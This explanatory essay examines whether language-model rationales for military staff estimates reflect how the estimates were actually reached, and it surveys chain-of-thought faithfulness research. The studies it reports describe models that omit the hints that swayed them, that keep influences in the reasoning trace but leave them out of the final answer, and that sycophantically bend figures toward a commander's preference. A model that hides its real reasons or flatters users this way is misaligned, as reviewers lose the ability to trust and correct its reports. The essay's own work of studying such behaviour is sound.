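# Unfaithful language-model rationales as evidence in the review of staff estimates

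## Staff estimates drafted by language models, and what their reviewers see

A staff estimate is a reasoned judgment that a section of a military staff prepares to help the commander make a decision. It may cover what the enemy will do, how long a movement will take or how much risk a plan carries. Staffs have begun to draft these estimates with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model can supply both the judgment and the reasons for it, but the reasons may not be what produced the judgment, even if they read well. The officer who has to approve the estimate, often in a hurry, will check whether the reasons are coherent. It is unclear how much this check helps the officer judge whether the estimate is right.

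### Who writes and reviews a staff estimate

A headquarters divides its staff into sections by function, such as intelligence, operations, logistics and personnel, and each section keeps estimates for its own field. According to the U.S. Army's *Modification of the planning process for sustainers part 2*, an article for logistics planners, even a battalion should have at least a logistics estimate, a personnel estimate and one from the chaplain. Marine Corps University's *Refinement of Staff Estimates and Estimates of Supportability*, a teaching text, adds that staff estimates become the first drafts of the matching parts of the plan or order. An error that reviewers miss can therefore reach the units that carry out the order.

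The Army calls a staff estimate a "running estimate" because the staff section keeps it up to date throughout the operation. *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, a 2024 paper on large-scale combat operations (LSCO) by Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, takes its definition from Army Doctrine Publication (ADP) 5-0, the 2019 manual on the operations process. A running estimate is a continuous assessment of the current situation, which the staff uses to determine whether the operation is going as the commander intended and whether the operations planned next are supportable. The paper takes the contents of an estimate from the 2022 edition of Field Manual (FM) 5-0, on planning and orders. An estimate should include facts, assumptions, the status of friendly units down to two echelons below, enemy activities and capabilities, civil considerations, and conclusions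 and recommendations with the associated risk.

The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) sets out the military decision-making process, a planning method with seven steps: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, development of courses of action (the alternative plans), analysis of those courses, comparison of them, approval, and production of the order. Staff sections update their running estimates in the first step and continue to do so in all the others. One of the guide's techniques, a three-column drill, shows the kind of reasoning involved. A brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel on hand and can therefore manoeuvre for only another 24 hours, so it should ask higher headquarters for 400,000 gallons more and set a limit to its advance in case the fuel does not come.

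The staff writes and checks its estimates under time pressure. As a rule, the commander leaves at least two-thirds of the available time for subordinate units to do their own planning, so the staff has at most a third.

The reviewer, often the section chief, is the officer or analyst who decides whether a drafted estimate may go forward. ADP 6-0, the U.S. Army's 2019 doctrine on command, describes critical thinking as determining whether a given argument justifies accepting its conclusion as true, which closely fits the reviewer's task. Villanueva and colleagues want sections to brief the commander on conclusions and leave out the homework, but to be able to show it on request so that others can verify it. They compare this to the sum 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, where the commander needs the 9 and the staff must be ready to produce the 2, the 4 and the 3.

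This kind of check assumes that the section worked from the figures it presents, which is not certain even with human staff. The U.S. Army recognises intuitive decisions as legitimate when time is short, and defines them as conclusions that the decision maker reaches without expressly knowing how. An officer who later writes up such a judgment is giving a justification, which may not match how he reached it. The gap between the justification and the actual process can be wider with a language model because of how the model produces text.

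### How a language model produces an estimate and its reasons

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights that its developers have adjusted by training on vast amounts of text. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Developers also train the model to follow instructions and to produce answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. The model generates both an estimate and the reasons beside it token by token. If the draft contains the words "because the road is in poor condition", the software picked those words using probabilities the network computed from the preceding text. They may correspond to the computation behind the estimate, but nothing in this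 process guarantees it.

"Rationale" here means any text a model gives as the reasons for its estimate. It can be a reasoning trace, a reasoning summary or a post-hoc explanation, and the difference matters to a reviewer.

A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes before its answer. The model takes the trace as input when it computes the answer, so the trace can affect the result. If the trace contains a wrong distance, the answer may well be wrong for that reason. But the trace may not include everything that affected the answer.

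A reasoning summary is a shortened account of the trace and is often the only part a user sees. It may omit the step that mattered, and a reviewer who reads the summary instead of the trace would then miss that step.

A post-hoc explanation is a justification that the model writes after its answer. An officer can get one by typing "explain how you arrived at six hours". The explanation cannot have affected the answer, which was already on the screen. The model writes it from the question, the answer and the rest of the conversation.

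Vendors differ in how much of a model's reasoning they display. OpenAI has withheld the raw traces of its reasoning models since releasing the first, o1, in September 2024, and shows users a summary instead. Google has offered summaries of its Gemini models' reasoning since 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lets users read the full trace of its R1 model, released in January 2025. Any of these products will write a post-hoc explanation if the user asks for one. The published accounts of military use discussed below do not show which form, if any, the officers saw.

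### What staffs do with these tools in 2026

Adoption is uneven. Canter (2026), who has worked as a staff officer in the Pentagon and the White House, writes in *Automating the Action Officer* that the typical Pentagon staff officer does essentially the same work as a predecessor in 1956. But new tools are arriving, and a commentary in the defence outlet War on the Rocks lists two from this year. Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June, continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns the results into options for commanders. ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, joined the department's GenAI.mil platform in August for planning and logistics work that involves many documents. The commentary recommends starting with the running estimate when automating staff work, and predicts that officers will move from building the analysis to questioning it.

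The most detailed account of a staff using such tools is an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point by Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, three captains on the staff of a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division. During an exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, the brigade produced three complete operations orders, each in about 23 hours. For one of them, the lead plans officer stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while a tool transcribed him. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the correct format. The staff also used AI to extract tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order, to prepare a first draft of the mission analysis, and to generate awkward questions for a synchronisation meeting. The plans officer, the commander and the operations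 officer developed the courses of action by hand, without AI.

The captains call the most dangerous failure they saw "hidden confidence", meaning output that is well written but factually wrong, with nothing to flag the error. Their examples are wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (map lines used to coordinate an advance), plausible-sounding names of control measures that were not in the original order, and time-distance calculations that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. The captains write that the section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat AI output as validated.

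That explanation describes an attitude. The article does not describe how the chiefs found each error or count the errors, and its list cannot include any that nobody caught. Still, an officer can find each listed error by checking the text against something outside it: the division's order, the map or a second calculation. A control measure with an invented name looks right on the page, and an officer has to compare it with the original order to discover that it does not exist. The captains' own remedy would also support such checks, since they want every brigade to have a single authoritative source for its data, version control and a named validator for each class of product before it adopts AI at all.

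Other programmes go further than the brigade did and use the machine to draft courses of action as well. The Army Research Laboratory took its experimental platform COA-GPT (Course of Action Generative Pre-trained Transformer) to the exercise Project Convergence Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. The account on DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes it as a testbed with components that researchers can swap and an interface in which leaders at several echelons direct AI agents by drawing on a shared map. The laboratory wants to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. The account gives no figures on how often the resulting plans were right.

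In the autumn of 2025, the Air Force's Shadow Operations Center-Nellis ran a trial in Las Vegas called DASH 3. Six companies and one in-house team supplied tools, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kind of problem, such as how to route a strike or move aircraft to another base. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own report, the tools generated courses of action in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97 percent of those from the best tool viable and tactically valid. People working by traditional methods took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options earned that rating.

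War on the Rocks cautions that the 97 percent was a single vendor's result, and that the vendor had normalised the data, cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the narrative material before running its software on the problem. It adds that the whole process was a two-week sprint, far from a full deployment. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Col. John Ohlund, whose team led the trial, said the organisers had deliberately put the human participants under stress and given them problems outside their normal training, with unclassified substitutes for the systems and data they knew. He considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

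The 48 percent is therefore a poor measure of what a practised staff achieves on familiar ground, and the 97 percent is weak evidence of how a tool would perform if it had to work from raw reports. The ratings also apply only to the plans. The published accounts do not report whether the tools gave reasons for their plans or how well an operator could spot the unworkable ones by reading, and they do not identify the best tool as a language model. An earlier trial in the series, DASH 2, suggests that unworkable plans may be hard to spot. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told reporters that AI tools in that trial produced ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, but that not all of them were viable (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather.

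### An example: the river crossing

A fictional case makes the reviewer's position concrete. A brigade plans to cross a river, and the enemy has a reserve some distance away. The commander needs to know whether that reserve can reach the crossing site before the brigade is over. A language model drafts the estimate, with this rationale:

- The reserve is 60 km from the crossing site and will move at 15 km/h, so the march takes four hours.
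- It needs two hours to prepare, which brings the total to six hours.
- The friendly crossing takes five hours.
- The crossing is therefore safe, with an hour to spare.

The reviewer checks the reasoning. Sixty divided by fifteen is four, adding two makes six, and six is more than five. The factors are distance, speed and preparation time, which an officer would expect to see, and the conclusion follows from them. They all appear as numbers in a sum, but U.S. Army doctrine distinguishes between two kinds of content here. It assigns movement rates, which can go into tables and calculations, to the science of war. It assigns uncertainty about the enemy to the art of war, and judging how soon this particular enemy will be ready to move involves that uncertainty.

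An error of thirty to sixty minutes, the size that the section chiefs found at Fort Polk, would use up half or all of the one-hour margin. The reserve would arrive after five hours, just as the crossing ends, if it either moved at 20 km/h or needed one hour to prepare instead of two. The rationale gives no source for its speed or preparation time. The reviewer also cannot tell from the text whether the model used this sum to reach six hours, or reached six hours in some other way and wrote a sum to fit. A rationale may be plausible without being faithful or sound, and the estimate may or may not be accurate in any of these cases.

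Suppose the reviewer finds no fault in the rationale. It is coherent, it reads like the work of a competent intelligence section, and the commander is waiting. What has the reviewer learned about whether the reserve needs six hours?

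## Four properties that can come apart: plausible, faithful, sound, accurate

The reviewer of the river-crossing estimate has confirmed that the rationale reads well and that its sum is correct. How much the reviewer can infer from this about the six hours depends on four properties that people tend to merge when they talk about "good reasons". A rationale can be plausible, faithful or sound, and an estimate can be accurate.

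### What each property means and who can check it

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) to stop conflating plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A model trained to imitate human explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, but that training does not make them faithful.

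Plausibility depends on both the text and its reader. A reviewer can judge it by reading, but another reviewer may disagree. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical diagnosis whose technical vocabulary convinces a layperson, while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. Similarly, an officer who has followed this enemy for months may question "two hours to prepare" when a newcomer would accept it.

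Faithfulness is a relation between the text and the model, so nobody can establish it from the text alone. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge it by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Researchers who ask people to rate explanations are measuring plausibility. A test of faithfulness has to involve the model, for example by changing the prompt and observing whether the answer changes as the rationale implies. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation loses information about the process it describes, so Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful one a "unicorn". They would rather ask whether explanations are faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input.

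A rationale is sound if its premises are true and support its conclusion. To check the premises, a reviewer needs the evidence, such as the intelligence section's reports on how the enemy has moved before. A reviewer who only redoes the sum has checked part of the support and none of the premises. Logicians use "sound" more strictly, for arguments whose true premises make the conclusion certain. Estimates about an enemy almost never meet that standard. Their premises make the conclusion probable at best, so a rationale can be sound in the looser sense used here and still lead to a wrong estimate.

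Accuracy is a property of the estimate, not of the reasons given for it. Nobody can confirm it before the event, though a second estimate based on other evidence can make it seem more or less likely. Afterwards, the staff can compare the estimate with the actual arrival time, if it has first decided how large an error is acceptable. If the reserve never leaves its assembly area, the staff may never find out whether the six-hour estimate was right.

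### What the prompt contained

The reviewer does not know that the officer who prompted the model pasted in planning notes, including a line saying that the commander prefers this crossing site. The reports in the prompt gave the distance and described the road, but did not settle how long the reserve needs to prepare. Because of the line about the commander, the model estimated the preparation time at two hours. Without that line, it would have estimated one hour, which would have reduced the total to five hours and removed the margin. The commander's preference is not evidence about the enemy, and the rationale does not mention it.

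Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter their users. Herrewijnen and colleagues count it among the reasons people find models' explanations so plausible, since readers more readily accept an explanation that fits what they already expect or believe.

The rationale is partly faithful. The model may well have added four and two to get six, as the text indicates, but the text omits where the two came from, and the decision depends on that figure. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation. The reviewer is in much the same position if he assumes that the two hours came from intelligence reports.

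### Five versions of the crossing

None of the four properties guarantees another. In all five versions below, the estimate is six hours and the friendly crossing takes five.

| Version | Plausible | Faithful | Sound | Estimate accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The preference produced the two hours, but the enemy's past moves support the figure | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The enemy's past moves produced the two hours, but the reserve is ready early | yes | yes | yes | no |
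| The preference produced the two hours, and errors in speed and preparation time cancel out | yes | no | no | yes |
| The preference produced the two hours, and the reserve needs only one | yes | no | no | no |
| As in the row above, but the rationale mentions the preference | no | yes | no | no |

Suppose that the reserve took about two hours to prepare on each of its last four moves and does so again. The reviewer checks the premises against the intelligence section's records, finds them true and approves the estimate, and the reserve arrives after six hours. The hidden influence did no damage this time. But the model didn't use the records to draft the estimate, so it would have written two hours even if they had shown one hour. The accuracy of this estimate therefore gives the staff no reason to trust the next one more.

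Now suppose those records were in the prompt and the model took its figure from them. The premise that the reserve has needed about two hours in the past is true whatever happens next. On the day, the reserve is already lined up for an exercise with its engines running, so it leaves at once and reaches the river after four hours, while the brigade is still crossing. The reviewer could not have discovered this from the rationale.

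An estimate can also be right by luck. If the reserve moves at 20 km/h, the march takes three hours instead of four, and if it needs three hours to prepare instead of two, it still arrives after six hours, so the estimate is accurate even though both premises are false. Reviewers who look only at the arrival time after the operation will record a success, and the staff may keep using the same figures. For a reserve 120 km away, they would estimate ten hours (eight to march and two to prepare), but the enemy would need only nine.

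If the reserve needs only one hour to prepare, the commander's preference does harm, because it led the model to give two hours when it would otherwise have given the right figure. The enemy then arrives just as the crossing ends, not an hour later, as the staff expected. Two hours is plausible, so a reviewer without special knowledge of this enemy has no reason to question it. The wrong draft may also match, word for word, the draft in which past moves support the figure, so a reviewer who only reads them will treat them alike.

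Finally, suppose the model had written, "Preparation time is two hours because the commander prefers this site." No reviewer would accept this. The commander does prefer the site, but that doesn't support a conclusion about the enemy. It is nevertheless the most useful rationale of the five, because the reviewer now knows exactly which figure to look up. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats an explanation's usefulness to its recipient as separate from its plausibility and faithfulness. This rationale is very useful but has very little plausibility. Models may rarely write such a sentence, because developers train them on ratings and a rater would probably mark it down.

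A rationale can still help without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words its answer supposedly depended on. It actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. The highlighting has nothing to do with how the system works, but users would make better decisions with it, because the explanations look better when the answers are right. A reviewer could benefit from unfaithful rationales in the same way if the plausible ones usually came with accurate estimates. Whether they do has to be measured, because it doesn't follow from the definitions.

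Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people evaluate a model's explanation as an argument on its merits, not as a faithful account of how the model reasoned. That suits a reviewer who can trace every premise to a source, because where the two hours came from then makes no difference to this estimate. In the same paper, they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems to conflict with the proposal. The two positions are easier to reconcile when the reviewer cannot check some of the premises. An enemy's preparation time is often one of these, and a reviewer who cannot verify the figure has to rely on where it came from.

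### Officers rationalise too

One objection is that none of this is unique to machines. Officers also pick up the commander's preferences and afterwards write up their judgments in terms of distance and speed. Psychologists have gathered a good deal of evidence that people give reasons that were not their actual reasons.

The classic source is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had played a part when interviewers asked about it directly. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to prompt particular answers. For example, "ocean"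 and "moon" were meant to prompt the name of the detergent Tide. The pairs raised the frequency of the target answers from 10 to 20 percent. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers, and instead gave reasons such as Tide being the best-known brand.

A third experiment resembles the crossing more closely. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, although these were essentially the same in both. They insisted that they disliked him because of these traits, when the traits irritated them because they already disliked him. An officer who knows which site the commander wants could make the same mistake, and sincerely believe that they favored the site because of the enemy's slow preparation.

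Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people are asked why they did something, they use shared theories of cause and effect to find a plausible reason and report that. Their paper describes a test of this idea by Nisbett and Bellows. Participants read a long file on a job applicant in which the researchers varied five details, such as her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. They then judged her on four qualities and reported how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who had not seen the file, predicted how such details would influence them. The predictions closely matched the participants' reports, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. The participants' reports also matched the true effects on their judgments of the applicant's intelligence (0.94). The match was poor or absent for how much they liked her and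 how sympathetic and flexible they thought she would be (between −0.31 and 0.14). The analysis is disputed, and a later reanalysis concluded that participants had some access to their own reasoning.

If the explanation is right, invented reasons are so convincing because the person who gives the reason and the person who hears it share the same ideas about what ought to matter. In the intelligence result, people reported correctly where their culture has clear rules about which facts should count, which suggests that officers' accounts deserve more trust where staffs have such rules. Staffs have them for movement rates but not for how quickly a particular enemy will react, so an officer's account of the four hours for movement is probably closer to the truth than the same officer's account of the two for the enemy's reaction.

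Experiments on "choice blindness" show individual people giving reasons for choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed the switch at once in 13 percent of cases, and in no more than 26 percent when suspicions voiced later were included. Some cited features that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations given for the switched photographs and those given for real choices.

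The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010), shoppers who tasted jam or smelled tea detected no more than a third of the switches. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two. When participants discussed their answers, 69 percent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier. Rates vary with the material, though. Participants in the first experiment of *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* detected 40 percent of 131 altered answers, and those in *Self-delivered misinformation* corrected 61 percent of 161.

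This evidence has limits as a guide to officers. Most of the choices were matters of taste or opinion that people made quickly and without documents. Nisbett and Wilson say that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a conceptual objection to the stocking study, arguing that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper may truthfully report having compared the weave, even if position biased the comparison. A reviewer would still need to know about that bias. In more recent work, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues ran five studies in which people chose between options such as homes to rent and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers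 compared these reports with the process they inferred from the choices by computer modelling. Morris presents the results as a challenge to the view that people have little insight into how they decide.

### Four differences between an officer and a model

The objection is partly correct, because an officer's coherent write-up is also weak evidence of how the officer reached the judgment. But a headquarters has never relied on the write-up alone. It also knows the officer, and four features of that relationship seem to be missing with a model.

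A section chief can ask the officer where the two hours came from and, if the answer is a report, ask to see it. Questions about the officer's own thinking are less productive. Nisbett and Wilson describe an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, whose subjects had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Most solved it soon after Maier casually set one cord swinging, but fewer than a third of them mentioned this hint, even after persistent probing. Some had first seen a useless hint, and all of them credited the useless one. Skilled questioning may do better, though few section chiefs have the training or the time for it. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, Petitmengin repeated the switched-photograph experiment with an expert interviewer who helped some participants describe how they had chosen, and these participants detected the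 switch in 80 percent of cases.

A model will also answer questions, but its answer is another post-hoc explanation. However, an officer can rerun the prompt without the line about the commander, which is impossible with a colleague who already knows what the commander wants. One rerun proves little, since Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that identical prompts can produce different answers and that removing a comma can change the result. The officer would learn more by running each version several times.

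The officer also has a record. A chief who has worked with a captain for a year may know that her timings tend to be optimistic. That knowledge is reliable only if somebody has compared her estimates with events, and many estimates are never tested because the plan changes or the enemy stays put. Luck also distorts a short record, and officers change posts. A staff could give a model a much longer record by running it on hundreds of past cases with known outcomes. That record would apply to the version and kind of prompt the staff had tested, and might no longer hold after the vendor updated the model.

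An officer is accountable in a way that a model is not, because he can lose the commander's confidence or a promotion for signing a careless estimate. This threat gives him a motive to check the figures, but it doesn't improve his insight into his own reasons. It can also bias the estimate, since an officer whose career depends on the commander has more reason than any program to find the preferred site safe and to write a rationale that will look defensible later. When a model drafts the estimate, the reviewer who approves it is accountable.

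Agreement between people who look at the same question is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. If two officers each get such an estimate wrong one time in five and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong one time in twenty-five. If two sections give the same planning notes to the same model, an error in one draft will probably appear in the other, and the chance that both are wrong stays close to one in five. Human colleagues are less independent than the one-in-twenty-five figure assumes, because they attended the same schools, read the same intelligence summary, and have usually heard the same commander. A reviewer who knows which site the commander prefers is open to the same influence that produced the two hours in the draft, and may find the figure reasonable for that reason.

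## How researchers test whether a rationale is faithful

Researchers test for hidden influences, such as the commander's preference in the crossing estimate, by altering the prompt or the rationale, running the model again and recording any change in the answer. The methods detect different faults, and researchers disagree about what a bad result means.

### Why a rationale can be unfaithful

Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that when a model writes a post-hoc explanation, it has no access to information about the process that produced the answer. An officer who asks why the reserve needs two hours will probably get the sort of reason that accompanies such figures in military writing, for example that a battalion has to load ammunition and form up. That reason may be a good one, but it is not what led the model to its estimate.

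A trace does not necessarily cause the answer that follows it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the conclusion may already be determined before the model writes out the steps. (They call this "post-hoc reasoning", although the text precedes the answer.) For example, a model can probably work out that sixty kilometres at 15 km/h takes four hours without any written working. If it writes out the division anyway, the division may have played no part in the result. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, cite research by Dutta and colleagues that found a single model solving problems by shortcuts while also following the step-by-step procedure.

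According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), the effect of training on ratings depends on the kind of model. When a user tells an ordinary chatbot to think step by step, its trace is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. Developers train reasoning models to write a long trace before the answer, but they largely reward the final result, so training shapes the trace only through its contribution to results that score well. This removes some of the pressure to please a reader but doesn't reward a complete account of what influenced the answer.

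### Planting a cue

In a cue test, the researcher plants the hidden influence and therefore knows what an honest rationale would have to mention. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint and picks option B. The researcher then asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now picks C, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the rationale mentions the professor. The disclosure rate is the share of answers that switched to the hinted option whose rationale mentions the hint. Answers that did not switch are excluded because there is nothing to disclose.

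Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this method to draw wide attention to the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they planted features, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers, that shifted the models' answers although the rationales never mentioned them. The essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the usual research term for a trace) sets out the inference. If the answer changes with the planted feature but the rationales leave that feature out, the answer cannot have come from the question through the written reasoning alone.

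Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to two reasoning models in 2025, using six types of hint. Young gives the models' disclosure rates as 25 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Jia and Mu cite the same study for a rate below 20 percent, which may be for particular hints or settings rather than the average.

Young's own study is much larger. He gave 498 exam questions to 12 models with publicly available weights, using the same six types of hint, each pointing to a wrong option. Five of the six were sentences or tags added to the prompt, and these moved the answer in 10,276 cases. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 acted as judge, deciding whether each trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. It found disclosure in 69.7 percent of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Model size explained almost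 none of this variation. In roughly one of every ten runs with an added hint, the hint moved the answer and the judge found no disclosure in the trace.

These rates depend heavily on who does the judging. Young's second procedure first searched the trace for words such as "professor" or "expert" in a suitable phrase and counted any match as disclosure. Three other language models judged the remaining cases. This procedure put overall disclosure at 82.6 percent.

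| Hint in the prompt | Disclosure, Claude judge | Disclosure, keyword search first |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags appear to contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

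The expert hint, which puts the preference of someone with authority in the prompt, is the closest to the crossing example, and the two procedures differ most on it. A model might write in its trace that the commander prefers this site, and then justify the two hours by typical reaction times. A keyword search would count that as disclosure. A judge who asks whether the figure rests on the preference might not, and a reviewer would agree with the judge, because the trace still bases the figure on how fast the enemy reacts. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under one procedure and seventh under the other, although Young considers the ranking of the models stable across the two.

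The design of the hints also matters. In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8 percent of the hints, nearly twice the rate he gives for Chen and colleagues' study. He suggests that the difference comes from his more explicit hints, a broader criterion for disclosure and possible updates to the model. Neither figure is therefore a general estimate of how often a trace omits something important.

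The test also covers only the influences that researchers thought to plant. A model may disclose a professor's opinion every time and still leave out a commander's preference. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It reported 94.6 percent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of the helpful ones. If staff prompts have a similar effect, a reviewer might see a warning about a suspicious line in the planning notes but no mention of the unremarkable lines that shaped the estimate.

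### What the final answer leaves out

Most of these rates describe traces, which many reviewers never see. In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the trace and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. The study covers the same 12 models and 10,506 cases in which the model chose the hinted wrong option.

In 55.4 percent of these cases, only the trace contained hint words. Both texts contained them in 32.4 percent, neither did in 11.8 percent, and only the final answer did in 0.5 percent. Hint words therefore appeared in about a third of the final answers and almost nine out of ten traces. The models varied widely. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, none of the 819 final answers contained a hint word, although 93 percent of the traces did. For Qwen3.5-27B, the trace alone contained one in only 19.6 percent of cases.

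Young hypothesizes that training causes the gap. If developers reward only the final answer, a model may learn to leave the hint out of its answer, where it would look suspicious, and keep it in the trace, where it helps the model reach the rewarded answer. The difference in length could also explain part of the gap. The traces typically ran to thousands of tokens, whereas the prompt asked the model to select a single option, and a short answer omits most reasons, good or bad. Some of the search words, such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", are also common enough to appear in a long trace by chance.

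Even so, the direction of the result matters to a headquarters, because an officer who files the final answer and discards the trace may lose the only mention of what influenced the figure. Young did not test reasoning summaries, so his numbers do not show whether a summary would be closer to the trace or to the final answer in how often it mentions such influences.

### Interfering with the trace

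Other researchers keep the question the same and alter the trace. If the answer depends on the written steps, removing or corrupting them should change it. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a model of 175 billion parameters (weights) and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what remained. On algebra word problems, the model's answers with and without the trace differed more than 60 percent of the time. On three sets of mostly school-level science questions, they differed less than 10 percent of the time.

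The researchers also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four, which makes 7.2 percent of the population. The researchers changed the 24 to 20 in the middle of the trace and let the model continue. It calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent. The written step clearly affected the answer in this case.

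Lanham and colleagues ran two further tests to see whether a trace helps by giving the model more computation to work with, or by carrying information in its exact wording that a human reader would miss. They found no sign of either. Replacing the trace with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over having no trace, and rewording it did little harm.

A more capable model can do more without its trace. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a trace more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, the larger models depended less on the written steps, and all the models depended less on them when the sums were easier. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examines whether the pattern holds outside the one model family Lanham and colleagues used. Its title refers to the worry that a measure of dependence on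 the trace may partly reflect how good a model is at the task.

Jia and Mu studied the effect of difficulty directly in 2026. They took questions that a small Google model, Gemma-2-9B, had answered correctly in at least three steps. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and forced the model to continue from there, because a model shown the damaged trace in a new turn could have started over from the question. Across 21,238 continuations, the model carried the error through to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time on school mathematics, 22.3 percent on general exam questions and 40.9 percent on hard reasoning problems. Its normal accuracy on these sets was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 percent.

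This comparison has a flaw, which Jia and Mu acknowledge. They had put false numbers in the mathematics problems and false statements in the others, so the kind of error might have caused the difference. They therefore tested the missing combinations and found that difficulty still explained the difference far better than the kind of error did. False statements in school mathematics carried through in 6.5 percent of cases, while false numbers in hard arithmetic carried through in 64.5 percent.

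Other parts of the finding are less secure. Two human annotators agreed perfectly on which continuations had carried the planted error through, but in one group of hard-problem cases that had been classified this way, they judged that the model had ignored the error in 40 percent. That casts some doubt on the 40.9 percent figure, though less on the trend. All three models in the study were small. The one with reasoning training carried fewer errors through and showed a weaker effect of difficulty, and a staff in 2026 is likely to be using reasoning models.

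If the pattern holds for larger models, it affects the two parts of the crossing sum differently. The division is easy, so the model might write "four hours" even after someone had changed the speed in the trace. The preparation time is harder to determine, so a figure in the trace is more likely to affect the total. The written "two hours" is therefore worth checking, but a mistake in it would also end up in the estimate.

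The effect of corrupting a step also depends on where the step is in the trace. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes corrupting steps at different positions in 100 traces for each of three tasks. According to Young, the text influences the answer less beyond 70 to 85 percent of the trace's length. The closing sentences, which a hurried reader may read first, could therefore have the least influence on the answer.

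Interference can miss an influence that shaped the trace itself. In the crossing example, suppose a researcher changes "two hours" to "three hours" in the trace, and the model then answers seven instead of six. The rationale passes the test because the answer follows the written figure, but the commander's preference produced the original figure, and the trace still does not mention it. Jia and Mu therefore claim only to test whether the trace shapes the answer, and they leave open what shaped the trace.

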